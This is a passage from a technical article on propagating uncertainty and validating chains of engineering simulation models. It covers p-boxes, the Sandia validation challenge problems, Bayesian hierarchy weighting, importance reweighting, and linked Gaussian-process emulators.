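The box gets wider at each handoff. If the sled model has its own uncertainty of 3 m/s either way, the range becomes 125.3 to 142.8 m/s. The widths add in full, so five such stages would add 15 m/s either way. The bound therefore holds even if every stage errs in the same direction, which protects against correlations that nobody has measured. After enough stages, though, the box may be too wide to rule anything out.

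The number of runs also grows with the number of interval inputs. The nozzle took 2,000 runs with only one. Roy and Oberkampf recommend trying at least three values of each interval input in combination with all the others. Five such inputs make 243 combinations, or 24,300 runs with 100 random draws each. Two stages with five interval inputs each, run together as a chain, make 59,049 combinations and nearly six million runs. Passing on only the p-box avoids rerunning the first stage but loses the link between each curve and its radius. *Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2016) reduces the computation by replacing the slow calculations with fast approximations.

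### Intervals against probability distributions

Bayesian statisticians would give the exit radius a probability distribution expressing how strongly they believe in each value, and would get one distribution for the thrust and one probability of failure. In *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem* (2016), Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues, including Roy and Oberkampf, argue against this when data are scarce. They say that the result then depends heavily on the analyst's prior beliefs and tends to understate the uncertainty. They add that a decision maker can't see how much of a single curve comes from evidence and how much from assumption. They accept that their own approach gives larger uncertainties, "sometimes much larger".

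But an interval is also a judgement, because whoever sets its ends claims that the value can't lie outside them. The ends of the radius interval have a physical basis. The calculation also treats the 45.3 N for model form as a firm limit, although it comes from a 95% prediction interval around a fitted line. Choudhary and colleagues say they don't claim their total is a guaranteed bound.

Their own problem also shows how hard a p-box can be to act on. Sandia had invented a company with 450 storage tanks and asked competing teams whether the tanks were safe, meaning that the probability of failure was below 0.001. Choudhary and colleagues calculated a probability between 0 and 0.0034. Because that range includes both safe and unsafe values, the evidence could not show that the tanks were safe, and they concluded that the tanks were not. This rule is reasonable if a leak would be a disaster.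 But a company weighing the cost of 450 new tanks against the risk would want to know whether 0.0034 is likely or barely possible, and a p-box doesn't contain that information.

*Assessment of Model Validation, Calibration, and Prediction Approaches* (2019), a Virginia Tech thesis, compared how tightly the rival methods enclosed the true lift and turning force on a wing with flaps. It treated the results of a detailed airflow simulation as the truth and used a much simpler theory of thin wings as the model. A modified area metric generally did best where data were sparse or the extrapolation was large. Bayesian updating of a discrepancy term did best where there were plenty of data covering the whole range of use. This is one test problem, from Roy's own university, but the result is plausible and gives each camp some support. Roy and Balch themselves say that calibration may be appropriate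 for a prediction at 1.8 MPa, which is inside the range of their tests.

The modified metric separates the area where the measurements exceed the simulation from the area where they fall below it, so the box can widen more on one side. For the tanks, the two areas were 2,210 and 21 pounds per square inch, so the measured stresses were nearly always higher than the simulated ones. The ordinary metric would have added the two areas and widened the box equally in both directions.

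### Adding errors, or combining their squares

A simulation has several numerical errors, which come from the grid, from stopping an iterative solution early and from rounding. Roy and Oberkampf add them. If each estimate is a true bound, the sum is a guaranteed bound on the total. Other engineers treat the errors as random variables and add their variances, which gives a smaller total. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009) uses a root-sum-square of this kind when it compares a simulation with an experiment:

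$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2} .$$

The three terms are the uncertainties from the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement. If $E$ is the simulated value minus the measured one and the errors follow a normal distribution, the model's own error lies within $E \pm 2u_{\text{val}}$ with 95% probability. The standard evaluates the model at the test conditions, and Oberkampf and Roy extrapolate beyond them.

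Roy and Oberkampf call the random treatment "unfounded". They argue that a coarse grid acts like a badly adjusted instrument, which is wrong in the same direction every time. The nozzle's grid figures support them, since the 64-cell run was too low and would be too low again if repeated. Even so, Roy and Balch wrote a year later that it was an open question whether to represent numerical errors as intervals or as probabilities.

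If engineers combined the nozzle's 45.3 and 36.9 N by root-sum-square, they would subtract 58.4 N instead of 82.2 N. The 95% figure would be about 2,589 N, and the nozzle would still fail, but by a much smaller margin.

Neither rule makes full use of knowing an error's direction. Choudhary and colleagues noticed that the computed stress in the tanks fell every time they refined the grid. The coarse grid was overestimating it, so they widened the p-box only towards lower stress. The nozzle's thrust rose with every refinement. Widening its p-box only towards higher thrust would leave the 95% figure at 2,602 N, and the nozzle would pass by 2 N. That margin means little, because a 5% level estimated from 100 random pressures is uncertain by about 8 N.

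### Data for another quantity, or another system

Roy and Oberkampf name two situations that their framework doesn't address. In the first, experimenters have measured some of the model's outputs but not the one the decision depends on. In the second, most or all of the data come from systems only distantly related to the real one, such as its separate components.

Both are common in chains. A river team may have good measurements of flow and none of the water level at the bridge. The area metric for flow is in cubic metres per second, so nobody can add it to a p-box in metres. The team can widen the p-box for flow before passing it on, which covers the runoff model, but that does nothing for errors in the river model. (Tests of components raise further problems, which the next section takes up.)

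The tank problem was of the first type. Failure depends on stress, but the company had measured only how far the tank walls moved. Choudhary and colleagues ran their model under 125 combinations of pressure, liquid level and liquid composition, and used the results to build a formula that converts wall movement into stress. They applied it to the measured movements and compared these "experimental" stresses with the simulated ones. Because the formula came from the model under test, an error in the model's relation between movement and stress would affect both sets of stresses, and the comparison would not reveal it.

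The tank data also came from tests at different pressures and liquid levels, with one measurement at each place. To combine them, the team used *u-pooling*, which replaces each measurement with its percentile in the distribution that the model predicted for that test. A measurement higher than 90% of the predicted values becomes 0.9. Engineers can then pool the percentiles from different tests, which should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the model is right. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) extends u-pooling to p-box predictions, which give each measurement a range of percentiles.

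*Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) describes a different approach for models that combine highly reliable theory with a less reliable part, such as a simulation that uses the conservation laws with an approximate formula for friction. The modellers represent the uncertainty of the less reliable part mathematically, so that it reaches every output, including ones that nobody has measured. They check whether the available data are plausible under the complete model, then separately assess whether the model can support the prediction. The approach resembles that of Portone and colleagues, who put an uncertain term inside the equations, and it depends on the reliable theory remaining reliable under the new conditions.

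King, Arsenlis and colleagues, including Oberkampf, studied models of how nuclear reactor materials change over time, which have to extrapolate far from accelerated experiments. They describe the treatment of model form uncertainty as less well established than that of other kinds of uncertainty, particularly when the tested range and the range of intended use overlap only partly or not at all.

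## Why tested parts do not make a tested chain

Engineers can test a missile's materials and components many times, but they may fly the complete missile only rarely. They therefore build confidence in their simulations from the parts upwards. Oberkampf and colleagues recommend arranging the tests in a *validation hierarchy* of four tiers, and illustrate it with a hypersonic cruise missile:

| Tier | Example | What the tests are like |
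|---|---|---|
| Complete system | The missile in flight | A true validation test is extremely difficult, if not impossible |
| Subsystem | The airframe's heat protection | Real hardware, difficult and expensive |
| Benchmark | Hot, fast air flowing over a coating that burns away | Specially built hardware, a few physical processes at once |
| Unit problem | The same air flowing over a simple shape | One physical process, closely measured |

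Test data are plentiful for individual parts, at the lowest tier, and scarce for the full system, where people have to make the decision. Urbina, Mahadevan and Paez attribute this to cost in *A Bayes network approach to uncertainty quantification in hierarchically developed computational models*. The opening chapter of the National Research Council's 2012 report advises engineers to calibrate a parameter at the lowest tier that provides the data they need, because other influences complicate calibration at higher tiers.

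The hierarchy depends on what Oberkampf and colleagues call "linear-system thinking", the belief that assessing a simulation on each part of a system builds confidence in the simulation of the whole system. They warn that this works less well when processes interact strongly from one tier to the next.

### Four ways a good test result can mislead

When engineers test the river model by itself, they give it a measured flow. In the chain it gets a computed flow, which has its own error and may lie outside the tested range. The more inputs a stage has, the more likely it is that at least one will be outside its tested range. Suppose a stage has ten independent inputs and the tests cover the middle 90% of each. A new case falls inside the tested range on all ten only about 35% of the time, because $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The National Academies chapter says that in problems with many parameters,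 virtually any new case is an extrapolation. Tests of joined components can have the same problem. A chapter in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* notes that experimenters may have shaken the components at levels unlike those in the full system.

The test may also measure a different quantity from the one the next stage needs. A model can predict the average stress in a part accurately but the maximum stress badly. If the tests checked the average and the next stage computes cracking from the maximum, a good test result is weak evidence that the next stage receives accurate input.

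Some effects occur only when the parts are combined. In the missile example, the airflow over the burning coating affects the optical sensor that guides the missile. Separate tests of the coating and the sensor would not show this.

Finally, errors that are acceptable in each stage can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose a wind farm's chain has a model of the wind reaching the site, a wake model that gives the speed at each turbine, and a power curve. Each team accepts its model if tests show that it is accurate to within 5%. Below full power, output goes roughly with the cube of the speed, so if all three models are 4% too high, they all pass and the predicted output is

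$$1.04^3 \times 1.04^3 \times 1.04 = 1.32$$

times the true output.

Three errors in the same direction would be bad luck, unless they had a common cause. But independent errors are also a problem. If each has a standard deviation of 2.5%, each model is within its 5% tolerance about 95% of the time. The standard deviation of the output is then

$$\sqrt{(3 \times 2.5)^2 + (3 \times 2.5)^2 + 2.5^2} = 10.9\%,$$

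and there is a 36% chance that the output is wrong by more than 10%. To predict the output to within 5% with the same confidence, the teams would have to hold every stage to about 1.1%. They can't know this unless somebody starts from the accuracy that the decision needs and works backwards. The National Research Council recommends specifying the quantity of interest and its required accuracy early in validation.

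### The heated slab

In May 2006 Sandia National Laboratories held a workshop to compare methods for predicting beyond the available tests. The organisers wrote three problems, on heat transfer, a static frame and structural vibration, and generated the "experimental" data from a truth model that they said they would never reveal (Field 2008, *Overview of Sandia Validation Challenge Workshop*).

The thermal problem concerned a device that behaves like a slab heated on one face. Liu, Bayarri and colleagues (2006), in *A Bayesian Analysis of the Thermal Challenge Problem*, describe what they received. There was a formula for the temperature, and there were three sets of data, which follow the tiers of the hierarchy:

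- measurements of the material's conductivity and heat capacity
- "ensemble" tests of heated slabs in four combinations of thickness and heating
- "accreditation" tests in a fifth combination, closer to the real use.

The question was whether the heated face would exceed 900 °C after 1,000 seconds under stronger heating than in the ensemble tests. The regulations required the probability of this to be below 1%.

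At the heated face, after this much time, the formula comes to nearly

$$T \approx T_0 + \frac{q\,t}{\rho L} + \frac{qL}{3\kappa},$$

where $T_0$ is the starting temperature, $q$ the heating rate, $t$ the time, $L$ the thickness, $\rho$ the heat capacity and $\kappa$ the conductivity. The second term is the average warming of the slab, and the third is the extra warming at the heated face. With the average measured properties the result is about 810 °C. An engineer who passed those averages to the formula as plug-in values would see a margin of 90 degrees and approve the device.

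Liu and colleagues first drew the two properties at random from distributions fitted to the material data. The estimated chance of exceeding 900 °C was 8% with a medium-sized set of data and 6% with the full set. They then used the slab tests to estimate the formula's bias, and the figures became 2% and 4%. Using the full set instead of the medium one therefore lowered the estimate before the slab tests were included and raised it afterward. All four figures are above the 1% limit, but if the limit had been 5%, the device would have failed on material data alone and passed once the slab tests were included.

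One source of bias was already visible at the lowest tier, where the measured conductivity changed with temperature although the formula assumes it is constant. Liu and colleagues used only measurements at 500 °C or above, so that the distribution they passed on would suit the high temperatures of the real application.

Other teams, including Oberkampf with Scott Ferson and Lev Ginzburg, used other methods. Hills, Dowding and Swiler report in *Thermal challenge problem* that every approach predicted that the device would fail the requirement, but that the estimated probabilities varied by a factor of about ten. The estimates varied this much even though the problem was easy, as the organisers had left out measurement error, numerical error and strongly coupled physics, and everyone used the same formula. Since the truth model stayed secret, nobody could check which estimate was closest.

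### The storage tanks

In 2014 Sandia posed the storage-tank problem that Choudhary and colleagues analysed. The organisers wanted teams to go all the way from data to a recommendation. Hu (2014), in *The 2014 Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Workshop*, describes what they supplied:

- the manufacturer's old specifications
- measurements of the liquid, and of material cut from a tank that had exceeded a safety limit
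- wall movements of two tanks under pressure in a laboratory, and of four tanks in service that also held liquid
- a program that computed wall movement and stress on four grids.

The teams could not change the program, which modelled only the cylindrical part of a tank and left out its rounded ends. A tank counted as failed if the predicted stress exceeded the strength of the metal.

Hu (2015), in *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop and the ASME VV&UQ Journal*, lists the answers without naming the groups:

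| Group | Probability of failure | Group's qualification |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.0075 and 0.0068 | High uncertainty |
| C | Between 0 and 0.0034 | |
| D | 0.0000000000000005 | 99% confidence |
| E | 0 | Low credibility of the simulation |
| F | No prediction | Data too poor |

If all 450 tanks were under the extreme load, group A's figure would mean that about three would fail, and group D's would mean that none ever would. According to Hu's poster in *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*, some participants chose to replace the tanks, some chose to keep them, and some made no decision.

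Group D's probability estimate shows how much a result can depend on an untested assumption. In a normal distribution, a probability that small corresponds to a point about eight standard deviations from the mean. Choudhary and colleagues point out that the strength data came from ten places on a single tank. Ten measurements can't show the shape of a distribution that far out, so most of the estimate's precision must come from the shape the group assumed.

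Every group had the same data and the same program, so none of the differences came from the tanks. A company that hired only one group would have received a probability without knowing how much it depended on the choice of method. Hu concluded that there was no "right" answer and that all six responses were valid. That may be fair to the groups' strategies, but whether the tanks are safe enough does have a right answer.

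### Carrying evidence up the hierarchy

Statisticians have tried to calculate how much a test of a part should count towards a prediction for the whole. Sankararaman and Mahadevan (2015), in *Integration of model verification, validation, and calibration for uncertainty quantification*, connect the tiers with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which points represent uncertain quantities, such as parameters, outputs and measurements, and arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others. New data about one quantity then change the probabilities of all the quantities connected to it. The paper covers both model chains, where a component model's output becomes an input of the system model, and cases where tests of simpler objects supply parameters for the system model.

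Suppose engineers calibrate a parameter $\theta$ on data $D$ from a component test. Its distribution narrows from $f_0(\theta)$ to $f(\theta \mid D)$. They then validate the component model on other data and get a probability that it is good enough. The law of total probability combines the two possibilities:

$$f(\theta) = w\, f(\theta \mid D) + (1 - w)\, f_0(\theta) .$$

The weight $w$ is the probability that the model is valid. If validation goes badly, $w$ is small and the engineers rely more on what they believed before the test.

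Engineers may learn little about a system even from a valid component model. Li and Mahadevan (2016), in *Role of calibration, validation, and relevance in multi-level uncertainty integration*, therefore added a measure of *relevance*. It compares the *Sobol indices* of the component test (the shares of its output's variance that come from each input) with those of the system. One version, in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, treats each set of indices as a vector and defines relevance as the squared cosine of the angle between the two. Identical indices score 1, and a test that depends only on inputs that don't matter to the system scores 0.

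Say that conductivity accounts for 90% of the variance in a laboratory test and heat capacity for 10%, but that the shares in the real device are 40% and 60%. The relevance is

$$\frac{(0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6)^2}{(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)(0.4^2 + 0.6^2)} = 0.41 .$$

If the model also has an 80% probability of being valid, and the engineers treat the two as independent, the test gets a weight of 0.33. If the test had narrowed the standard deviation of the conductivity from 10% to 2% without changing the average, weighting would raise the standard deviation back to about 8%.

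This may be too cautious. The laboratory test scored badly partly because it isolated conductivity, as a good unit test should. If the device uses the same material at the same temperature, its conductivity is the same, regardless of how much heat capacity matters.

In *Bayesian Uncertainty Integration for Model Calibration, Validation, and Prediction*, Mullins and Mahadevan applied the weighting to the storage tanks. They calibrated the metal's stiffness, the wall thickness and three other parameters on the laboratory tests, which applied only pressure. They validated the model on the tanks in service, which they judged closer to the real use. They calculated the probability that the model's average prediction was within a set tolerance of the measurement at each measured place. On one tank this probability was 0 at one place and 0.98 at another, and the average over all places and tanks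 was about 0.4.

They therefore gave the calibrated parameters a weight of 0.4 and assigned the other 0.6 to wider distributions centred on the manufacturer's specifications, with a spread of 5–6% taken from building codes. The resulting failure probability was 0.0075, the highest in the table.

Mullins and Mahadevan say that the figure is very uncertain. It was very sensitive to their assumption that one tank varies from place to place about as much as tanks vary from one another. They also averaged the scores for all places equally, although the places with the greatest stress matter more for failure. The weighting is also limited because it allows for faults in the model by widening the ranges of the parameters, and no value of stiffness or thickness can add the tank ends that the model leaves out.

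The squared cosine depends on several judgements, so it is a less objective measure of relevance than it looks. Someone has to choose the ranges over which the inputs vary and whether to square the cosine. Without squaring, the score above would be 0.64. More seriously, the sensitivities for the system usually come from the system model. If that model leaves out an effect that appears only in the complete system, the component test can score a perfect 1 and still provide no information about that effect.

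The National Research Council accepted in 2012 that experts have to judge relevance. It advised analysts to record these judgements and check how much reasonable changes to them alter the prediction. It also listed unsolved problems, such as how to combine sensitivity analyses of small-, medium- and large-scale models into a single analysis of the whole.

Newer work uses system data where they exist. *Multi-Level Bayesian Calibration of a Multi-Component Dynamic System Model* (2026) calibrates the component models on their own data, passes the resulting distributions up as priors, and recalibrates them on data from the higher level. Working in stages avoids a single calibration that could take too much computation. The system data can also correct a component estimate that doesn't suit the system. But if the system model is faulty, recalibration can move a correct component parameter to a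 wrong value, which hides the fault, as in the joint calibration of two stages described earlier.

### Testing the whole chain

An *end-to-end test* feeds the first stage real inputs and compares the last stage's output with what actually happened. It can reveal mistakes at the handoffs between stages, such as a wrong unit, and inputs that push a stage outside its tested range. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* adds that experiments on the real system can reveal phenomena that no model includes because nobody anticipated them. The X-43A's first flight revealed such phenomena, but the aircraft was lost.

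A chain can pass an end-to-end test because its errors cancel. If each stage of a two-stage chain has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10%, about 28% of such chains would match the test to within 5%. In roughly 60% of those matches, at least one stage would be wrong by more than 5%. *Development and Use of Engineering Standards for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Lee, Ghia and colleagues) describes engineers who make the grid finer or coarser until the result agrees with the experiment, then call this validation.

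Engineers can spot cancelling errors more easily if the test also measures the quantities passed from one model to the next. For the river chain, they would record the rain and the flow as well as the level at the bridge. A single flood then tests each stage under the conditions it meets in the chain. Oberkampf and colleagues consider agreement reached after the experiment "merely brass at best", so they also advise making the prediction independently of the experiment.

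Full tests are often too expensive or dangerous, and when failures are rare there may be too few devices to test. If each device has a failure probability $p$, the probability that all $n$ devices survive is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure probability of 1% with 95% confidence, engineers would need to test 299 heated devices without a failure. For the tanks' limit of 0.1%, they would need 2,995 tanks, but the company has only 450. They would also have to load each tested tank to the extreme conditions, which could damage tanks that were safe.

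The Council advises checking models at several levels of integration where possible. Engineers who can't test a whole chain may still be able to test two neighbouring stages together. That covers the handoff between them, although it can miss effects that arise only when all the stages are connected.

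## Computing uncertainty through a whole chain

Engineers who have a distribution for every uncertain input, and an estimate of each model's own error, can calculate the distribution of the final result by *Monte Carlo simulation*. This means running the models many times on inputs drawn at random. For the river chain, they draw one possible rainfall, run the runoff model on it, and add an error drawn for that model. They run the river model on the resulting flow and add an error drawn for the river model, which gives one possible level at the bridge. After 1,000 such passes, the share of levels above the wall estimates the chance of overtopping. (If some inputs have only an interval, the draws go inside an outer loop over the intervals, as in Oberkampf and Roy's method.)

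The method doesn't require linear stages, normal distributions or small errors, and the number of passes doesn't have to grow with the number of uncertain inputs. With 1,000 passes, the 10.6% chance of overtopping from the earlier example would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Quadrupling the passes would halve that error.

The difficulty is computing time. If one stage takes 10 hours to run, 1,000 passes take 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months on one machine. Estimating the chance of a rare failure takes far more passes. To estimate a 0.1% chance, the limit for Sandia's storage tanks, to within about a tenth of its value, engineers would need about 100,000 passes, or a million hours.

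### Keeping each draw in one piece

Suppose two tributaries meet above the town, and a different team runs the runoff model for each. Local rain gives each tributary's flow an error with a standard deviation of 10 cubic metres per second. A regional storm over both valleys adds a second error with the same standard deviation, and this error is identical in both tributaries. The combined flow contains the storm's error twice, so its variance is $10^2 + 20^2 + 10^2 = 600$ and its standard deviation is 24.5 cubic metres per second.

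An end-to-end simulation gets this right automatically, because each pass sends the same storm to both runoff models. Suppose instead that each team sends the river modellers only a distribution of its own flow, and the modellers draw one value independently from each. Both distributions are correct, each with a variance of 200, but the independent draws will often pair a wet storm in one valley with a dry one in the next, so the combined variance falls to 400. The calculated chance that the combined flow exceeds the forecast by more than 50 is then 0.6%, while the true chance is 2.1%.

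To avoid this, the teams can pass on their lists of draws in the same order, so that the river model runs flow number 37 from one tributary with flow number 37 from the other. If engineers tuned the river model on computed flows, each draw also needs its own calibrated parameters, as in cut calibration.

### Sampling each model in advance

An end-to-end simulation also requires running every model in order. That can be impractical when different groups own the models and run them on different computers, and a change to an early model means rerunning all the later ones. The method in *A decomposition-based approach to uncertainty analysis of feed-forward multicomponent systems* (Amaral, Allaire and Willcox, 2014) lets each team run its own model beforehand.

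Each team guesses a distribution for its inputs, called the *proposal*, runs its model on a sample from it, and stores the inputs and outputs. When the actual distribution arrives from upstream (the *target*), the team doesn't run its model again. It gives each stored run $y_i$ a weight

$$w_i \propto \frac{q(y_i)}{p(y_i)}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

where $q$ is the target density and $p$ the proposal density. Runs at inputs that turn out to be more likely than the team guessed count for more.

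Say the river team has stored 300 runs at flows spread evenly between 100 and 400, so $p = 1/300$. The runoff team then reports that the flow is equally likely to be anywhere between 200 and 300, so $q = 1/100$ in that range. The ratio $q/p$ is 3 inside the range and 0 outside it. About 100 runs fall inside the range and are weighted equally, so the new estimate is the fraction of those runs that overtop the wall.

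The weights correct each input by itself, but they don't restore the link between the two tributaries. For that, Amaral and colleagues use the shared input. If $r$ is the regional rain and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two flows, then

$$q(f_1, f_2) = \int \frac{q(r, f_1)\, q(r, f_2)}{q(r)}\, dr .$$

For each amount of regional rain, the formula combines the corresponding flows, then averages over the rain. The teams can estimate every density on the right-hand side from their stored runs by smoothing the samples into a continuous curve. Because of this smoothing, sharp jumps in the models reduce the method's accuracy.

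Amaral and colleagues tested the method on a cooled gas-turbine blade, with four models and 11 uncertain inputs. A heat-transfer model computes the temperature of the blade's metal, and a lifetime model uses that temperature to compute hours until failure. A performance model computes the engine's power, and an economic model combines lifetime and power into revenue. Under the paper's lifetime formula, a blade at 885 K lasts about half as long as one at 865 K. Hotter gas also gives more power, so drawing lifetime and power separately could combine the power of a hot engine with the long life of a cool one.

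With 8,192 stored runs of each model, the calculated revenue distribution came close to the one from a million runs of the full chain. The researchers then changed the ranges of several inputs, including the gas temperature, and calculated the new revenue distribution without rerunning any model. When they changed the cooling inside the blade, they had to rerun only the heat-transfer model.

The method is useful for chains like those in industry, where suppliers keep their models private. It isn't meant to save computation. For the same number of runs per model, it was less accurate than an end-to-end simulation, because a cautious team chooses a wide proposal distribution and many of its runs get almost no weight.

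Reweighting fails when the arriving inputs lie outside the range of the stored ones. If the runoff team had reported flows between 400 and 500, every weight would be zero and the calculation would stop. Partial overlap is more dangerous because the calculation still produces a result. If the reported flows were between 350 and 450, only about 50 stored runs would fall in that range, all of them between 350 and 400. Because the weights must sum to 1, those 50 runs would receive all the weight, and the result would omit the worse half of the reported flows, from 400 to 450.

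Amaral and colleagues recommend checking the *effective sample size*, $1/\sum w_i^2$, which is 300 if the proposal was perfect and 1 if a single run has all the weight. In the partial-overlap case it is about 50, which is a warning, but a team with a threshold of 40 would accept the result. It is safer to compare the two ranges directly as well.

### One emulator for each stage

If a model is too slow to run thousands of times, engineers can replace it with an *emulator*, a fast statistical approximation with an estimate of its own uncertainty. They usually choose a Gaussian process, the distribution over curves that Kennedy and O'Hagan used for model discrepancy. Engineers run the slow model at a few dozen well-spread inputs and fit the emulator to the results. For a model without randomness, the emulator reproduces those runs exactly, and its uncertainty grows with distance from them.

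For example, suppose the river model's output typically departs from its overall trend by 0.5 m, and the departures at flows of 300 and 320 have a correlation of 0.9. Before any runs, the standard deviation at 320 is 0.5 m. After one run at 300 it is

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} = 0.22 \text{ m}.$$

Far from every run, the correlation drops to zero and the standard deviation returns to its maximum of 0.5 m. An emulator's uncertainty outside its range therefore has a limit, which engineers set using runs inside the range.

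A *linked emulator* uses one Gaussian process per stage and computes the chain integral from the first section with emulators in place of the models. Engineers can do this by sampling an intermediate value from the first emulator and then a final output from the second, or by using formulas that calculate the mean and variance of the final output directly from those of the intermediate value. Kyzyurova, Berger and Wolpert published such formulas in 2018 for Gaussian processes with very smooth curves. *Linked Gaussian Process Emulation for Systems of Computer Models using Matérn Kernels* (Ming and Guillas, 2019) extended them to rougher curves, which suit many physical models better. The true distribution of the final output is generally not normal, so a normal distribution with the right mean and variance only approximates it.

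The simpler alternative is a *composite emulator*, which treats the whole chain as one model and learns only how the first inputs relate to the final output. According to Ming and Guillas, every training point then requires a run of the whole chain, even if only one stage is complicated. They also note that the relation between the first inputs and the final output can be much more irregular than the relation across any single stage, so it takes more points to learn. With linked emulators, engineers can use most of their runs on the difficult stage. But they have to choose the later stage's runs carefully, since evenly spread inputs to the first model can produce outputs that bunch together and leave gaps in the second model's training data.

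*Uncertainty quantification and propagation through complex chains of computational models* (Gow, 2021) compared the two approaches on a chain for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A slow model computes how a hazardous release spreads through the air and what dose a person receives, and a simple formula converts the dose into a probability of harm. One input is the dose that would harm half the people exposed, so a higher value means a weaker substance.

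The composite emulator, built from 20 runs, wrongly predicted that harm would rise again for the very weakest substances. By chance, the two runs with the weakest substances also had high doses, and the emulator couldn't separate the two effects. The linked emulator, built from 20 runs of the slow model and 50 of the quick formula, didn't make this mistake.

Gow then tried 25 artificial two-stage chains with sharp corners in their curves. Each emulator had a budget of 30 model runs, and Gow checked its predictions at 1,000 new points:

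| Emulator | Smallest error in | Largest error in | How often the 95% intervals contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked, by sampling | 14 chains | No chains | 92–99% |
| Linked, by formula | 8 chains | 10 chains | 43–92% |
| Composite | 3 chains | 15 chains | 56–99% |

The linked emulators usually predicted better, though in many chains the differences were small. The formula version gave intervals that were too narrow in every chain. Its worst coverage, 43%, came in the chain where its average predictions were most accurate, so checking only those predictions would not have revealed the problem.

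Gow attributes the narrow intervals partly to plug-in values. The formula version estimates each emulator's own settings from the training runs and then treats most of them as exact, while the sampling version allows for more of their uncertainty. But the formula version also assumed very smooth curves and the sampling version didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of plug-in values. Ming and Guillas's formulas would remove the difference in smoothness. Sampling took about 50 times as long, which matters if engineers need millions of predictions.

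Ordinary linear regression had a smaller error than all three emulators in 10 of the 25 chains, so 30 runs may have been too few for any emulator to learn these curves well. The advantage of linking isn't limited to Gow's examples, since *Fast and Accurate Emulation of Complex Dynamic Simulators* (2025) also reports that linked emulators outperform composite ones. It lists extensions to more layers and to models with many outputs.

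### Adding each model's own error at the handoff

An emulator's uncertainty covers only the gap between the emulator and the model. The gap between the model and the real river is a separate matter. Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, write that people forget this second gap most of the time. They give a procedure that includes both:

1. Choose the inputs to model 1. A decision that somebody wants to examine stays fixed, and an uncertain quantity gets a random draw.
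2. Draw an output from model 1's emulator.
3. Draw a value for model 1's discrepancy and add it to that output. The sum is the input to model 2.
4. Draw an output from model 2's emulator at that input, together with any other inputs it needs.
5. Draw a value for model 2's discrepancy and add it.
6. Repeat many times.

The draw in step 3 can add more uncertainty than all the emulators combined. Suppose the river and runoff emulators together contribute a standard deviation of 0.05 m in water level. Dent and colleagues suggest that a modeller with no better estimate could add, say, 10% for discrepancy. For a flow of 200 cubic metres per second, that is 20 cubic metres per second, or 0.2 m at the bridge if each cubic metre per second raises the water by 1 cm. The total standard deviation then rises from 0.05 m to about 0.21 m.

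A modeller can do better than assume a flat 10% discrepancy. Experiments on the model itself, such as letting a fixed parameter vary over time or adding random noise to its calculations, reveal part of the discrepancy. The modeller estimates the rest from expert judgement and comparisons with measurements.

The procedure treats the discrepancies of different models as independent, so if both river models ignore frozen ground, the two draws will wrongly cancel in some passes. When this is a concern, Dent and colleagues recommend diagramming how the uncertain quantities depend on one another. The modeller could then draw a single shared error for both stages.

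They also say that organisations usually run a few scenarios and leave the rest to the decision maker. None of the scenarios will happen exactly as modelled, and the decision maker knows least about how the models work.

### A county council's heating costs

In *Propagating uncertainty in a network of energy models*, Volodina, Challenor and colleagues (2022) linked two emulators for a county council in England that planned to replace a gas boiler with an electric heat pump. They used the linked emulators to project the cost of continuing to run the boiler.

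A heat-demand model computes the building's demand for each year from 2021 to 2050. Its inputs are the outdoor temperature, the efficiency of the equipment and how easily the building loses heat. OSeMOSYS, an open-source model of energy systems, then uses this demand and the gas price to compute yearly operating costs over the same period.

Passing 30 yearly figures with all their correlations would have been awkward. Two patterns explained 98% of the variance in demand, so the researchers reduced each demand projection to two numbers. Two patterns also explained 93% of the variance in costs. The linked emulator then passed a mean and a variance for each of the two demand numbers into the cost emulator.

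For comparison, Volodina and colleagues also ran the full demand model and gave its results to the cost emulator as exact inputs. The interval around projected costs was narrower, and they conclude that counting only the second model's uncertainty made the projection overconfident. They show the difference in a graph but don't quantify it.

Even the wider interval leaves out some of the uncertainty that matters to the council. The calculation has no discrepancy draw, so the interval describes only how far the emulators might be from the two models, and actual bills could differ by more. The gas price could vary only between a low and a high scenario, so the projections don't cover prices above the high one.

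### Neural networks as stages

Many newer chains contain neural networks, which learn a stage from examples. A network processes a number from another network the same way as a measured one, so if it was trained on cleaner inputs than it gets in the chain, it may rely on its inputs too much. One remedy is to give the network the uncertainty of its inputs as well.

Douglas, Mishra and colleagues (2024) made an early test of this in *Uncertainty Propagation within Chained Models for Machine Learning Reconstruction of Neutrino-LAr Interactions*. Their chain reconstructs particle tracks in a tank of liquid argon. The first networks group the detector's signals into fragments, and a later network decides which fragments belong together and which one came first. The researchers trained two versions of the later network on inputs with random errors of 10–30%. One version also received the size of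 each error, while the other received a constant in its place.

The informed version correctly judged which fragments belonged together 86.4% of the time, against 84.6% for the other, so it made about 12% fewer mistakes. It was only slightly better at picking out the first fragment, at 92.8% against 92.3%. The test favoured the informed version in one respect, because Douglas and colleagues generated the errors themselves and so the stated sizes were correct. A real upstream network might misjudge the size of its own errors.

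The next year, researchers studying the ACORN particle-tracking chain sent draws through several networks in a row. ACORN starts with a web of possible connections between detector signals. One network removes unlikely connections, a second scores the rest, and fixed rules join them into tracks. To get different draws from the same network, the researchers randomly switched off 10% of the units in some of its layers on each run, a technique called *Monte Carlo dropout*. Each run of the first network could remove different connections, so the second could receive a different web each time.

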